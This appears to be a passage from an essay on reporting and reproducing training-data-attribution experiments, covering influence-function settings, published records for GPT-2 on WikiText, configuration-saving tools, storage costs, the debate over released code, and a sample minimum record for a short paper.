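The other open question is how the solver's step size decays. The appendix's instruction to "decay the learning rate by 0.9 every 100 iterations" could mean multiplying the rate by 0.9 or cutting it by 90%. For the other datasets the factor is 0.5, so both readings give the same result. Multiplying is more likely, because optimisation software normally takes a multiplier. Suppose EK-FAC overestimates the damped curvature tenfold in some direction. Ignoring mini-batch noise, 300 iterations would leave about 4% of the starting error in that direction if the rate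 is multiplied by 0.9, and about 29% if it is cut by 90%. With published residuals, a second team could check which reading reproduces them.

### A fuller record of a similar run

EleutherAI, the research group behind Bergson, released *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state*. This release and ASTRA both follow the training recipe in the SOURCE paper, which is Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (the preprint's title is slightly different). The release can't reliably fill the gaps in ASTRA's record, because nothing shows that the two runs used the same seeds or files. Their targets also differed, since EleutherAI used 481 validation sequences and ASTRA used 100.

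The release is more useful as a model of what to publish. It includes the exact training configuration, the seed (1004), the precision, the loss at every step, and six intermediate checkpoints with their optimizer states. It also includes the influence scores, the curvature factors used to compute them, and the LDS of each target. Separate downloads contain models retrained on random halves of the data, with one set for each of five seeds. The summary page doesn't list the Bergson version or dataset commit, so a reader would have to look for them in the configuration file.

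Such a record becomes valuable when results differ. Quirke and colleagues compared SOURCE with EK-FAC on GPT-2 and WikiText in the Bergson paper, and the release makes the same comparison:

| | Quirke and colleagues | EleutherAI's release |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 64 | 8 |
| Targets | 50 | 481 |
| Outcomes used for the test | 400 retrained models | Five seeds, random halves of the data |
| LDS of SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.476 ± 0.015 |
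| LDS of EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.468 ± 0.015 |

SOURCE leads by 0.130 in the first experiment and by only 0.008 in the second. A reader who knew only the model, dataset and library could not explain the difference. The full record contains at least three possible explanations, though neither experiment varies them one at a time. The release also includes the retrained models and each target's LDS for both methods, so a reader can compute an interval for the difference between the methods.

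### Software that saves the settings

Much of the second column can come from the software. Bergson's pipelines run from short YAML files and save the result of each step. The sample TrackStar file in Quirke and colleagues' paper specifies the model, the training dataset and split, the target dataset and subset, the normalisation and the aggregation rule. It does not set the damping, seed or dataset revision.

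If a team published only this file, those settings would depend on the defaults in the next version of Bergson. But each Bergson command saves its complete configuration when it runs, and a user can launch a replication from that copy. The saved copy should include the defaults that the author never typed, so it is the better file to publish. It still won't show which dataset version was used if the user didn't request one.

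A complete record also includes the exact command. In Bergson's *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, the commands for K-FAC and EK-FAC both select the method "kfac", and one extra flag turns on the eigenvalue correction for EK-FAC. Readers of a paper that says only "we used Bergson's kfac method" can't tell which of the two was run.

The same documentation calls the curvature matrix a "preconditioner", but in ASTRA that term means the separate EK-FAC matrix that guides the solver. A field labelled "preconditioner damping" could therefore hold λ in one study and λ̃ in another, so a record should include the formula that uses the value.

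*Kronfluence*, the EK-FAC library by Bae, Dige and Asif that ASTRA used, can reload a full table of scores with one row per target and one column per training example. It stores curvature factors and scores under names that the user chooses. Other readers can't tell from a name such as "my_factors" how the factors were computed, so the author should publish the settings with them. The library handles standard linear and two-dimensional convolutional layers. The widely used Hugging Face version of GPT-2 stores its linear layers in a different type, so a team may have to convert the model first and should record the conversion.

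A paper that uses the shared retrained models from the *dattri* library can give the library version and the benchmark's name instead of publishing its own subsets.

No program can record why an author chose these 100 targets, or which damping values the author tried in an earlier notebook and forgot. A person has to fill in those fields, preferably before seeing the results.

### Objections to a longer record

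Most fields take a few words, but the relative residual needs extra computation, which authors may reasonably object to. In ASTRA's GPT-2 run, the solver processed 300 batches of 16 sequences for each target, or 4,800 sequences. Computing the residual on the full training set takes another 4,656 per target, which would nearly double the solver's work. Doing this for only ten of the 100 targets adds about 10%. Checking all 100 would process about 466,000 sequences, compared with about 7 million for the retraining test, which trains 1,000 models for three epochs on half the data. However, a curvature product may take more computation per sequence than a training step.

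A stronger version of this objection is that some fields may not matter for large models. According to Bergson's *Limitations*, influence functions seem sensitive to damping in some toy models, "although not obviously so at GPT-2 scale and above". If further tests confirm this, authors could skip the search over damping values in large models. They would still need to report the value they used, since it is part of the formula and adds only one number to the record. The statement is also tentative and doesn't give a range of damping values over which the scores stayed the same.

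Storage is a problem only for some files. The table shows approximate file sizes for an experiment on the scale of ASTRA's, assuming the smallest GPT-2 and uncompressed 32-bit numbers.

| File | Size |
|---|---|
| Lists of examples in 100 subsets | 58 kilobytes |
| Loss of 1,000 retrained models on 100 targets | 400 kilobytes |
| Scores of all training examples for 100 targets | 1.9 megabytes |
| One checkpoint without optimizer state | 0.5 gigabytes |
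| All 1,000 retrained models | 500 gigabytes |
| Gradients of all training examples, MLP layers only | 1 terabyte |

The first three files are small enough to email, and a reader can recompute the LDS from them. The gradients are the easiest to leave out, because anyone with the checkpoint and the data can recompute them. Bergson has a mode that stores only the scores.

A company with private data cannot release some files, but it can still complete most of the explanatory fields. It can publish its formula, damping, residuals, selection rule and number of targets without revealing any training text. If the targets are real conversations with users, they may be harder to release than the training data. In that case, the company could run the same analysis on a second set of targets written for publication and report how the results differ.

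### Whether released code is enough

*A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (Edward Raff and Andrew Farris, 2022) argues against relying on released code for reproducibility, though many researchers would release theirs and let readers look up whatever the paper leaves out. Raff and Farris think conferences have settled on asking whether submissions include code, with no evidence that this makes research more reproducible. They consider the focus on code misguided and potentially harmful, and think conferences should not force authors to submit it.

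Readers can test whether a paper's description is correct and complete only by writing a new program from it. If they always rerun the original program instead, a mistake in that program can spread to every study that reuses it.

This could plausibly happen with attribution code. The quick-start example in a public copy of Kronfluence's README loads the training split of the digit dataset twice, once as training data and once as "eval_dataset". The example is only a demonstration, but a student who copied it would be scoring training images against themselves while believing the targets were test images. Rerunning the student's code would give identical scores, but a written record that named the split would expose the mismatch.

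Code also stops working, or never works on another user's model. When Quirke and colleagues compared attribution libraries, *dattri*'s version of EK-FAC needed a patch to run on language models, and a Kronfluence function for distributing a model across several processors failed when some parameters were frozen. Users need a description of the computed quantity that doesn't depend on the code, so that they can check whether a patched version still computes it.

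The best reply to Raff and Farris is that authors can't describe choices they don't know they made. Authors also leave out details they think are unimportant, but their code must have a value for every setting. Quirke and colleagues rebuilt MAGIC from its paper, much as Raff and Farris would want, but the paper didn't give the batch size, which a released configuration file would have supplied. One line of ASTRA's code would likewise show what "decay by 0.9" means.

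Both sides are right about different columns of the field table. Authors should release code and saved configurations where they can, because these are the best source for the fields needed to rerun an experiment, but they are a poor source for the fields needed to interpret it. A reader shouldn't have to trace a minus sign through several files to find out whether a high score means helpful or harmful, and code doesn't explain how the author picked the targets.

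### A minimum record for a short paper

A workshop paper may have room for only one paragraph. The following invented example covers most of the first column and the most important items from the third:

> "Scores are ∇fᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹∇L, where f and L are mean token losses and a positive score means that removing the training sequence raises f. We scored the MLP layers of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) at its final checkpoint, step 1,746, against all 4,656 training sequences. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix of the average training loss. We chose λ = 0.01 from five values between 0.0001 and 1, using 20 separate targets. The median relative residual was 2% and the maximum was 6%. The 100 targets are a random sample of the test set, and we dropped none. We averaged scores over five training seeds; the mean rank correlation between two seeds was 0.4. The mean LDS over targets was 0.35, with a 95% interval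 of 0.24 to 0.46 from resampling 100 random halves of the data, each with ten retrained models."

The rest can go into a small archive linked from the paper:

- the saved configuration of every command, with library versions and seeds;
- hashes of the checkpoint and tokenizer, and the dataset revision;
- identifiers for the training examples and targets, with the target texts if they are public;
- the scores for each target and each training seed, before averaging;
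- the subset lists and the outcomes of the retrained models.

If the team had no budget for retraining, the paragraph should end with the sentence "We have not tested these scores against retrained models." A paper with only one training seed should give a similar statement in place of the correlation between seeds. Otherwise, readers may think the authors ran the test but left out the result.
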